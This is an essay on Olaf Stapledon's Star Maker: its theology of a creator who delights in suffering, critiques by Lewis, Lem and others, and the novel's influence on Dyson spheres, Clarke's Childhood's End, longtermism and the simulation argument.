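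One can read this as agreement. The narrator may have seen something that deserved worship, just as people usually find a mountain beautiful without being persuaded by argument. This reading is compatible with Stapledon's view that some attitudes are appropriate to reality and others are mistaken.

But the narrator has given reasons to distrust his own judgement. Faced with the cosmos of heaven and hell, he compares himself to "an infatuated lover who denies or excuses the flagrant faults of the beloved". He suggests that the Star Maker may only be tormenting himself in his creatures, that logic may tie remorse to betrayal in half-awakened minds, or that the maker might be trying to expel the evil from himself. He asks whether he worships only the good spirit and concludes that he worships both. The narrator even wonders if there is something cruel in his own nature.

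He had also made up his mind long before the meeting. In a passage that Hall quotes, the explorers agree that it must be right if the Star Maker is Love, and equally right if he is some inhuman spirit or does not exist. Since they promised their approval in advance, we can learn very little from it about the Star Maker.

Canavan hears compulsion in the chapter's closing phrase, "a dread mystery, compelling adoration", and is reminded of the monsters of the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft, which might compel adoration in a similar way. On balance "submission" seems the better word, though the narrator's submission is incomplete. He takes back his first protest in shame but not his second, and he never says that he was wrong about the beings who suffer in darkness. Hall quotes Stapledon elsewhere as saying that one may worship the spirit with praise or with horror, "or both at once". The narrator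 ends by doing both, though his horror is easier to justify than his praise.

### Lewis and the charge of devil worship

C. S. Lewis, the Christian apologist and novelist, had less patience with this mixture. In a 1943 letter to Arthur C. Clarke, he called the ending of *Star Maker* "sheer devil worship". According to Lewisiana's *Quotations and Allusions*, *Last and First Men* had helped prompt Lewis to try science fiction, but the philosophy that seemed to go with such books repelled him. A later Christian reviewer, William Holt, was milder, describing Stapledon's metaphysics as "an extremely remote and forbidding deism" in Christianity Today's *Olaf Stapledon, Neglected Titan*. That description is too mild, because deists usually believe in a creator who leaves the world alone, while Stapledon's attends to every life and relishes some of its horrors.

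Much of the text supports Lewis. The narrator says he adores the evil spirit along with the good one and glories in the Star Maker's inhumanity. Stapledon may have had a similar thought early on, since Canavan found the words "Dark God", crossed out, in what seem to be Stapledon's first notes for the novel.

Still, the narrator goes home to oppose cruelty, whereas one would expect a devil worshipper to take the devil's side. He doesn't treat the Star Maker's pleasures as a model for his own conduct. A Christian critic also has to consider that the most barbaric universe in the series is the one with a Christian heaven and hell.

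Lewis's objection applies even if the Star Maker is only a myth, because praise for a reality that includes torture needs defending whether or not anyone made it. If no such being exists, the narrator is serving no devil, but he claims truth only for the vision's temper, which is what Lewis objects to.

### A god who grows up

In *On Stapledon's Star Maker*, the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem describes the novel as an attempt at a modern theodicy, a justification of a creator in the face of evil. Lem objects to its logic. In a passage that Hall quotes, he argues that a god who matures must have begun imperfect and must be subject to laws of development that he cannot have given himself. Somebody or something else would have to account for those laws, so the Star Maker cannot be the ultimate source of everything.

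Hall builds on this by comparing the Star Maker with the God of classical theism, the tradition of Avicenna, Maimonides and Aquinas. Their God exists necessarily and depends on nothing. He has no unrealised potential, so he cannot change or learn. These thinkers also identify being with goodness and treat evil as a lack of being, much as darkness is a lack of light. It follows that God cannot will evil. Because he needs nothing, he creates purely for the good of his creatures. The Star Maker, by contrast, creates to enrich himself, so Hall classes him as a demiurge, like the craftsman in Plato's *Timaeus* who shapes the visible world but ranks below the eternal Forms he copies.

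The Star Maker's eternal aspect offers part of a reply. An eternal being might contain a history of growth much as an unchanging score contains a symphony that develops from bar to bar. This removes the contradiction between growing and being eternally complete, but it doesn't explain where the laws of growth came from. The Star Maker also still depends on finite things, because the narrator says of the eternal spirit that "Apart from them it had no being." Hall compares this to a man who goes back in time to beget his own father.

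Dependence may not be a defect. Anderson's comparison with Whitehead is more useful here, because Whitehead's God also changes with the world and obeys the same general principles as everything else. Hall also mentions that "absolute spirit" recalls Hegel, who on one reading held that spirit cannot exist apart from the world that embodies it. A follower of either philosopher could accept most of Lem's argument without treating dependence as a defect. The book is also a myth, and its narrator calls the relation between the eternal spirit and finite things typical of the irrationality of dreams. He doesn't know whether it expresses an important truth or none. Finding a contradiction in what he admits is a dream therefore shows little, though it does mean that nobody can use the dream to explain why there is a universe.

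Hall concludes that the novel's answer to evil is purely aesthetic. A maker who is not perfectly good needs no moral excuse, so evil exists because he likes what it adds to the work. A 1934 speech that Canavan found in the archive supports this reading. In it, Stapledon said that the end of life should not grieve us and that he wanted "the Cosmical Drama to be enjoyed" by someone, whether God, man or another.

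But "purely" goes too far. The Star Maker's aims come to include community and lucid, creative minds, which Stapledon thinks are good for creatures too. He mostly wants the right things, but he is willing to use people up to get them. Hall also overstates the contrast with classical theism. Aquinas, following Augustine, held that God permits evil only because he can bring good out of it. Permitting evil is different from enjoying it, but the narrator's question about those who suffer in darkness could be put to Aquinas too, since he would also have to explain what good their suffering does them.

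### No higher god

Smith connects the novel with the Gnostics, ancient religious groups who typically taught that a lesser, ignorant god had made the material world and trapped a divine spark in human beings. Salvation, they taught, came through knowledge of the true God beyond this lesser one. Smith looks in the novel for four marks of Gnosticism taken from the scholar Birger Pearson: knowledge that brings salvation, a divided view of God and of human beings, alienation from the cosmos, and the making of myths.

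Some of the parallels with Gnosticism are close, as when the narrator leaves his body to seek a hidden creator and finds one who seems cruel. But Smith offers no evidence that Stapledon used Gnostic writings, only that contemporaries such as Carl Jung and Hermann Hesse were interested in Gnostic ideas. The Gnostic theme of alienation from the cosmos also fits the novel poorly. The narrator often feels alienated, but the Star Maker loves his creatures for the finitude that a Gnostic would want to escape, and the narrator comes home glad to touch the heather.

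Smith notices the most important difference: the Star Maker is both the demiurge and the divine, which most Gnostic texts keep apart. A Gnostic can blame the lesser god for suffering and appeal to the greater one, but the narrator has nobody to appeal to. The young creator laughed at the first pain, and the eternal spirit the narrator finds beyond him understands that pain completely and still delights in it.

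## What Clarke, Dyson and later thinkers took from the book

The physicist Freeman Dyson said in print that he took the Dyson sphere from *Star Maker*. Arthur C. Clarke said that Stapledon had changed his outlook, but critics have to infer how this affected particular novels. Longtermism and the idea that we live in a simulation mostly just resemble parts of the book, and people can arrive at similar ideas without reading it. Admirers credit Stapledon with many inventions, but there is less evidence that others borrowed them from him. An essay on the website Centauri Dreams lists terraforming, genetic engineering, the Dyson sphere, interplanetary genocide and the cosmic mind, and suggests that his influence on our culture rivals Shakespeare's.

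### Artificial worlds and captured starlight

Stapledon took some of his own ideas about artificial planets from *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), by the British scientist J. D. Bernal. In his preface he thanks Bernal and hopes that he "will not strongly disapprove" of how the ideas are used. Bernal had proposed hollow globes about ten miles across, each housing twenty or thirty thousand people under a transparent skin that let in sunlight. In *Star Maker*, the Symbiotics build similar worlds, ranging in size from a very small asteroid to considerably larger than the Earth. Photosynthesis stations and solar generators sit just beneath the transparent shell, and concentric floors fill the inside. The Symbiotics arrange these globes in rings around their stars, sometimes with scores in an inner ring and thousands in an outer one.

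Bernal expected that humans would eventually tire of being parasites on the stars and would turn them into efficient heat engines. In the novel, the stars regard worlds that try this as parasites and burn them, so Bernal might well have disapproved.

The passage that made the book famous among physicists comes in the tenth chapter, where the explorers watch the history of the galaxy sped up. Utopia has spread everywhere, and every solar system is now surrounded by a "gauze of light traps, which focused the escaping solar energy ...", so the whole galaxy grows dimmer. The Nation calls this "maybe half a line" about Dyson spheres, which is accurate for the light traps, but Stapledon also spends several pages on rings of artificial worlds, which are closer to what Dyson had in mind.

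### Dyson's argument

In 1959 the physicists Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison proposed listening for radio signals from other civilizations, which would find only those that were transmitting. Dyson's one-page report of 1960, *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation*, suggested looking for the waste heat that civilizations would give off whether or not they wanted to communicate.

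Dyson argues that industry develops very quickly compared with stars, so any civilization we observe has probably existed for millions of years. He assumes that it has by then expanded as far as its supplies of matter and energy allow, and he uses our own solar system to estimate how far that is. Humanity in 1960 used at most about 10¹³ watts, and the Sun gives out 4 × 10²⁶. With growth of 1 per cent a year, population and industry would increase a trillionfold in about 3,000 years. The Sun's output is about forty trillion times the 1960 figure, and growth at the same rate would reach it in about 3,150 years.

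Such a civilization would also need building material. Dyson proposes Jupiter, which has a mass of 2 × 10³⁰ grams. Taking it apart would use as much energy as the Sun radiates in 800 years. Its matter would form a layer two or three metres thick if spread over a sphere at twice the Earth's distance from the Sun. Dyson thinks this would be enough for a comfortable habitat and all the machinery it would need.

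The captured energy can't simply disappear. People can use sunlight to run factories and grow food, but it ends up as heat, and the structure must radiate that heat away or keep getting hotter. Dyson gives only the resulting temperature, 200 to 300 kelvin, but the calculation is short. A sphere of radius *r* that absorbs the Sun's whole output *L* settles at the temperature *T* for which

*L* = 4π*r*²σ*T*⁴,

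where σ is a constant of nature, the Stefan–Boltzmann constant. At twice the Earth's distance, *T* comes to about 280 kelvin, or a few degrees above freezing. An object that warm shines most strongly in the infrared, at a wavelength of about 10 microns. The Earth's atmosphere happens to be transparent between 8 and 12 microns, so telescopes on the ground could look for it. Dyson recommended starting with nearby visible stars, especially those known to have an invisible companion.

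The physics is sound, but the assumption about growth is the weak point. Dyson says that population pressure will "ultimately drive" an intelligent species to use its whole star, barring accidents. By 1998 he was more cautious, speaking in an interview published as Web of Stories' *Detecting aliens through artificial sources of infra-red* of aliens "who are expansionist or have not controlled their populations". Stapledon's Symbiotics are a good counterexample. At the height of their power they stop founding new worlds and run their industries less intensively, because they are absorbed in contemplation and in exploring other galaxies by telepathy. The explorers mistake this for decline. When the Symbiotics later call for a vast increase in the number of worlds, it is because they want more kinds of mind, not because they are short of room. A telescope could still find the rings they had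 already built, but a people who made the same choice a few thousand years earlier might leave almost nothing to see.

Astronomers have found no confirmed Dyson sphere. One search used a catalogue of some 250,000 infrared sources from the IRAS satellite, which covered 96 per cent of the sky. The search could detect a complete sphere around a star like the Sun out to about a thousand light years. After the searchers ruled out natural objects that look similar, very few candidates remained, all of them ambiguous.

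### What Dyson owed, and what he changed

Dyson did not name Stapledon in the 1960 report. His clearest acknowledgement, which Dainton quotes, is in *Disturbing the Universe* (1979). Dyson says there that science-fiction writers had wrongly credited him with inventing the artificial biosphere. "I took the idea from Olaf Stapledon," he writes, "one of their own colleagues." He then quotes the light-trap passage, which he had read in a tattered copy of *Star Maker* picked up at Paddington Station in 1945. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Dyson, Freeman J*, he thought "Stapledon sphere" would be a better name than "Dyson sphere".

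Dyson's later acknowledgement, in Web of Stories' *The Dyson sphere*, also recorded in 1998, is harder to interpret. When the interviewer remarks that few other people would have dreamt of taking planets apart, Dyson replies, "I got that idea from Olaf Stapledon." He may have meant the sphere, but the novel also offers some basis for dismantling planets, because its obsolete worlds sometimes choose to die and give up their material for new ventures.

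Neither Stapledon nor Dyson proposed the solid ball around a star that people now imagine. Dyson used "biosphere" to mean any inhabited region, but readers took it to mean a sphere, partly because he had also written of a "spherical shell". Robert Bradbury, a writer on very large computers, complained in a 2001 mailing-list post that Dyson's report was badly written, and said that *Science News Letter* was describing a "hollow ball" within a couple of weeks. Several readers wrote to *Science* to object. In his reply, Dyson described a "loose collection or swarm of objects" on independent orbits, a phrase that appears in slides from the SETI Institute (2018). This swarm resembles Stapledon's rings of separate worlds. A rigid shell would be unstable, because the gravitational pull of a uniform shell on anything inside it cancels out. Nothing would keep the star at the centre, and a small push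 could start the two drifting towards a collision.

In the novel the galaxy dims, but Stapledon doesn't say what happens to the light. Dyson's main contribution was to see that the energy must come out again as infrared, which meant astronomers could test the idea. He also supplied the masses, the times and the thickness of the layer. He was modest about this work, calling the sphere "a little joke" in a 2008 interview quoted in Centauri Dreams' *The Dyson Sphere Search* (2022).

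Dyson left out nearly everything Stapledon cared about. His report has no communal minds, and its aliens capture starlight because their population has grown. He also doesn't consider whether a star might have interests. This was reasonable in a scientific report, but in the novel the light traps appear just before the stars begin to explode, and the worlds' whole attitude to stellar energy proves to be a terrible mistake.

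Dyson did not recommend the sphere as a goal for humanity. In 1960 he said he was describing what might have happened elsewhere. When Nadis asked him in a 2019 interview, *Freeman Dyson on Human Space Settlement*, whether we should try to harness all of a star's energy, Dyson said he preferred "the diversity of lots of little expeditions", like the Polynesians crossing the Pacific with their chickens, pigs and babies. Stapledon would have liked that diversity, but he would also have wanted the expeditions to develop telepathic contact with one another.

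### Clarke and the group mind

Penguin's page for *Star Maker* quotes Clarke as calling it "probably the most powerful work of imagination ever written". A blurb is weak evidence of influence, however, and Clarke's strongest statement about Stapledon's influence on him concerns *Last and First Men*. He found that book in the public library at Minehead soon after it appeared in 1930, and later wrote that "no book before or since ever had such an impact on my imagination". He said its vistas of hundreds of millions of years changed his whole outlook on the universe and influenced much of his writing.

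In 1948 Clarke persuaded Stapledon to lecture to the British Interplanetary Society, as Clarke recalls in *Last and first man of vision*, his review of Crossley's biography for Times Higher Education. Stapledon prepared a nine-page outline for the talk, which Crossley calls his most famous.

Critics commonly call Clarke's *Childhood's End* (1953) Stapledonian, and the circumstances make Stapledon's influence likely. In the novel, aliens called the Overlords take control of Earth and end war. Their real task is to look after humanity until its last generation of children merges into a group mind and joins the Overmind, a power that has absorbed many other species. The Overlords can never join it themselves. They resemble the Symbiotics, who also guide younger species towards a union that those species don't yet understand.

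Clarke's group mind is very different from Stapledon's, though. Members of Stapledon's communal mind stay distinct persons, with their own temperaments and love affairs. Clarke's children lose their names, their expressions and any interest in their parents. By Stapledon's standard they are hardly a community, and they look more like one of his bird-clouds, in which the single bird has only reflexes. Clarke also tells much of the story from the point of view of those left behind. The parents in *Childhood's End* lose their children for good, whereas Stapledon's narrator can come home to his wife.

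Clarke also differs from Stapledon on worship. *Childhood's End* closes with Karellen, the chief Overlord, reflecting that his people will go on serving the Overmind because they have no choice, but will not lose their souls. Stapledon's narrator, overwhelmed by the Star Maker, finds himself worshipping it, whereas Karellen obeys without worship. Karellen's response seems to me more dignified, and if Clarke was answering *Star Maker* here, he improved on it.

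Other supposed debts are less certain. The historian of science William Ashworth credits Stapledon with the "zoo hypothesis", on which advanced aliens study us without interfering, and with the rule in *Star Trek* against helping less developed civilizations. Stapledon's Symbiotics do hide from younger worlds, for fear of damaging their "independence of mind", until those worlds have built a utopia and begun to explore. But they secretly help some of them before then, which the *Star Trek* rule would forbid. Ashworth also traces Stanisław Lem's *Solaris* (1961) to Stapledon's intelligent swarms. But *Solaris* is about a living ocean, and Lem's swarm novel is *The Invincible* (1964). A closer parallel to *Solaris* is Stapledon's worlds made almost wholly of water, where a fixed network of fish-like creatures forms one organism with one mind. Lem knew *Star Maker* well enough to write an essay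 on it, but the likeness alone can't show that his ocean came from there.

### The far future

Longtermists hold that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority, and some certainly know Stapledon. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), includes his works among the speculations about the future that followed J. B. S. Haldane's *Daedalus*. Thomas Moynihan discusses him in *X-Risk* (2020), a history of how people came to think about human extinction. Dainton mentions a 2021 Stapledon lecture by the astronomer Milan Ćirković, who also writes on existential risk. These writers recognise Stapledon as a predecessor, but that does not mean they took an argument from him.

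The argument has other sources, and it does not depend on Stapledon's nebulae or telepathy. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compares peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He thinks the difference between the two wars is much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war prevents all the generations that might have followed.

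The link through Dyson is clearer. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, in *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), work out how a civilization might dismantle Mercury, build a swarm of solar collectors and use the power to launch probes to other galaxies. Stapledon's worlds have much the same ambition, but they try to send the stars themselves.

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) is the best comparison. Bostrom points out that stars are now burning with nobody using their energy. He estimates that our local supercluster of galaxies could support at least 10²³ people at a time, so that each second's delay in settling it loses about 10¹⁴ potential lives. He concludes that a utilitarian should still care far more about whether we ever settle it than about how soon, because the galaxies will last for billions of years. By his calculation, cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage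 point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

Stapledon's worlds worry about waste too. They see that the stars are running down and fear it is "already too late" to awaken the cosmos. After the war with the stars, they have to give up travel between galaxies because they have squandered the energy for it. Like Bostrom, they want vastly more minds, although they argue about whether numbers matter in themselves.

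Stapledon's cosmic minds differ from longtermists most in how they regard loss. The galactic mind calls all the suffering that led to it a "little price", and the cosmical mind foresees its own death with quiet interest. A longtermist would find nothing to praise in the end of such a civilization and would want to prevent or at least postpone it.

Part of this disagreement is about facts. In Stapledon's history, humanity dies out on Neptune with little effect on the galaxy, because thousands of other worlds carry on. If we are the only intelligent species within reach, our extinction might end the development of intelligent life. Someone who shared all of Stapledon's values but thought we were alone would have strong reasons to prioritize preventing extinction.

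As the exploding stars destroy world after world, the survivors fall into a mood of "exultant resignation", which Stapledon calls "appropriate to unavoidable disaster". Then some of them begin to suspect that the stars are alive. Their first attempts at contact fail, and most of the worlds return to the joy of acceptance. A few specialists in psychology keep trying and, with help from another galaxy, succeed. If everyone had resigned themselves as the majority did, nobody would have saved the galaxy. I think this is the best longtermist argument in the book, and Stapledon doesn't seem to notice how badly it fits his admiration for the worlds that died without resisting.

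We seldom know whether a real extinction risk can be avoided, so people who have trained themselves to praise either outcome may stop looking for a way to survive too early. But acceptance need not make people idle. Stapledon's last populations hollow out dead stars for fuel, rebuild their worlds at the size of planets or moons, and keep their culture going long after they have given up hope of any higher achievement.

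Dyson was less willing to accept the end. In *Time Without End* (1979), he treated a situation very like Stapledon's last age as an engineering problem. He argued that life in an ever-expanding universe might survive and have infinitely many thoughts on a finite store of energy by thinking more and more slowly and hibernating for longer and longer periods. Physicists have since found that the expansion is accelerating, which makes the scheme much harder to carry out.

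### Private worlds and simulated ones

In one of the Star Maker's early universes, the creatures share no physical world and have no influence on one another. Under the Star Maker's direct stimulation, each conceives an "illusory but reliable and useful physical world of its own" and fills it with imaginary inhabitants. The Star Maker uses mathematics to coordinate these private worlds.

Although this sounds like a simulation, it draws on a much older idea. Stapledon later refers to an "earlier experiment in 'pre-established harmony'", which is the German philosopher Leibniz's term for his own theory. Leibniz held that minds never act on one another but seem to because God has made their experiences match, like clocks set to the same time.

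Bostrom's *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003) starts somewhere else. Suppose that a fraction *f* of civilizations like ours survive long enough to gain enormous computing power, and that each of these runs on average *N* simulations of its ancestors, detailed enough for the simulated people to be conscious. If simulated and unsimulated histories contain about the same number of people, the fraction of all such people who live in simulations is

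*fN* / (*fN* + 1).

If one civilization in a hundred gets that far and each of those runs ten thousand simulations, there are a hundred simulated histories for every real one, and about 99 per cent of people with experiences like ours are simulated. Bostrom concludes only that at least one of three things is very likely: almost no civilizations reach that stage, almost none that reach it run such simulations, or we are almost certainly in one.

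Bostrom's paper on the simulation argument does not cite Stapledon or depend on his ideas. Stapledon may still have influenced it slightly through Dyson. For an estimate of what a planet-sized computer could do, Bostrom cites a manuscript by Bradbury on "Matrioshka brains", which are nested Dyson swarms built to compute.

The analogy between Bostrom's simulations and Stapledon's private worlds fails in several places. Bostrom's probabilities come from counting many civilizations that resemble ours, but Stapledon has a single maker who resembles nobody. Stapledon also places us in a different cosmos, one with a shared physical world. More important for Stapledon's purposes, simulated people could meet. If a computer runs a whole society, a husband and wife inside it affect each other, and their marriage may be as real as any. The creatures in the private worlds can never meet, so theirs must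 be one of the loneliest universes in the book. Each of them loves a figment, however well their maker matches their experiences.

The way the Star Maker watches his creations fits Bostrom's picture better. He usually sets the laws and starting state of a cosmos and watches what happens. Sometimes he breaks his own laws, adds new principles, or influences creatures' minds by revelation. He occasionally intervenes to make repairs, but more often he has planned the intervention from the start. Bostrom notes that simulators could likewise watch everything and override the physics of their simulated world, which would make them something like gods to the people inside. But they might be in a simulation themselves and have to fear the judgement of those running it, whereas Stapledon's narrator describes no one above the Star Maker who could judge him.

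In *Reality+* (2022), the philosopher David Chalmers grants that a simulator could have created our universe and have vast power over it and knowledge of it, but argues that this would not make the simulator worthy of worship. A teenager running a simulation might meet all three conditions. The Star Maker has a better claim, because he is supposed to be the source of everything valuable as well as everything terrible. But the narrator's awe at his power and lucidity would not persuade Chalmers that he deserves worship, and I don't think it should.

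The philosopher Eric Steinhart comes closer to Stapledon's series of creations in *On the Plurality of Gods* (2013), which argues for an endless hierarchy of gods, each responsible for one universe and each surpassed by better gods. Stapledon has one god, who improves with practice and eventually makes a last, most perfect cosmos. No universe in Steinhart's hierarchy is final, so nobody has to accept the misery in it as part of perfection.

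Lem connects the two subjects most clearly. Around the time he wrote about *Star Maker*, he published *Non Serviam* (1971), a review of an imaginary book by a scientist who breeds conscious beings inside a computer. The beings debate whether they owe anything to a creator who may not exist, and one of them argues that a just god could not demand love or punish doubt. The scientist agrees that they owe him nothing. He could add an afterlife to reward the believers, but would be ashamed to. He also knows that their world will end when the university stops paying for the computer's electricity.
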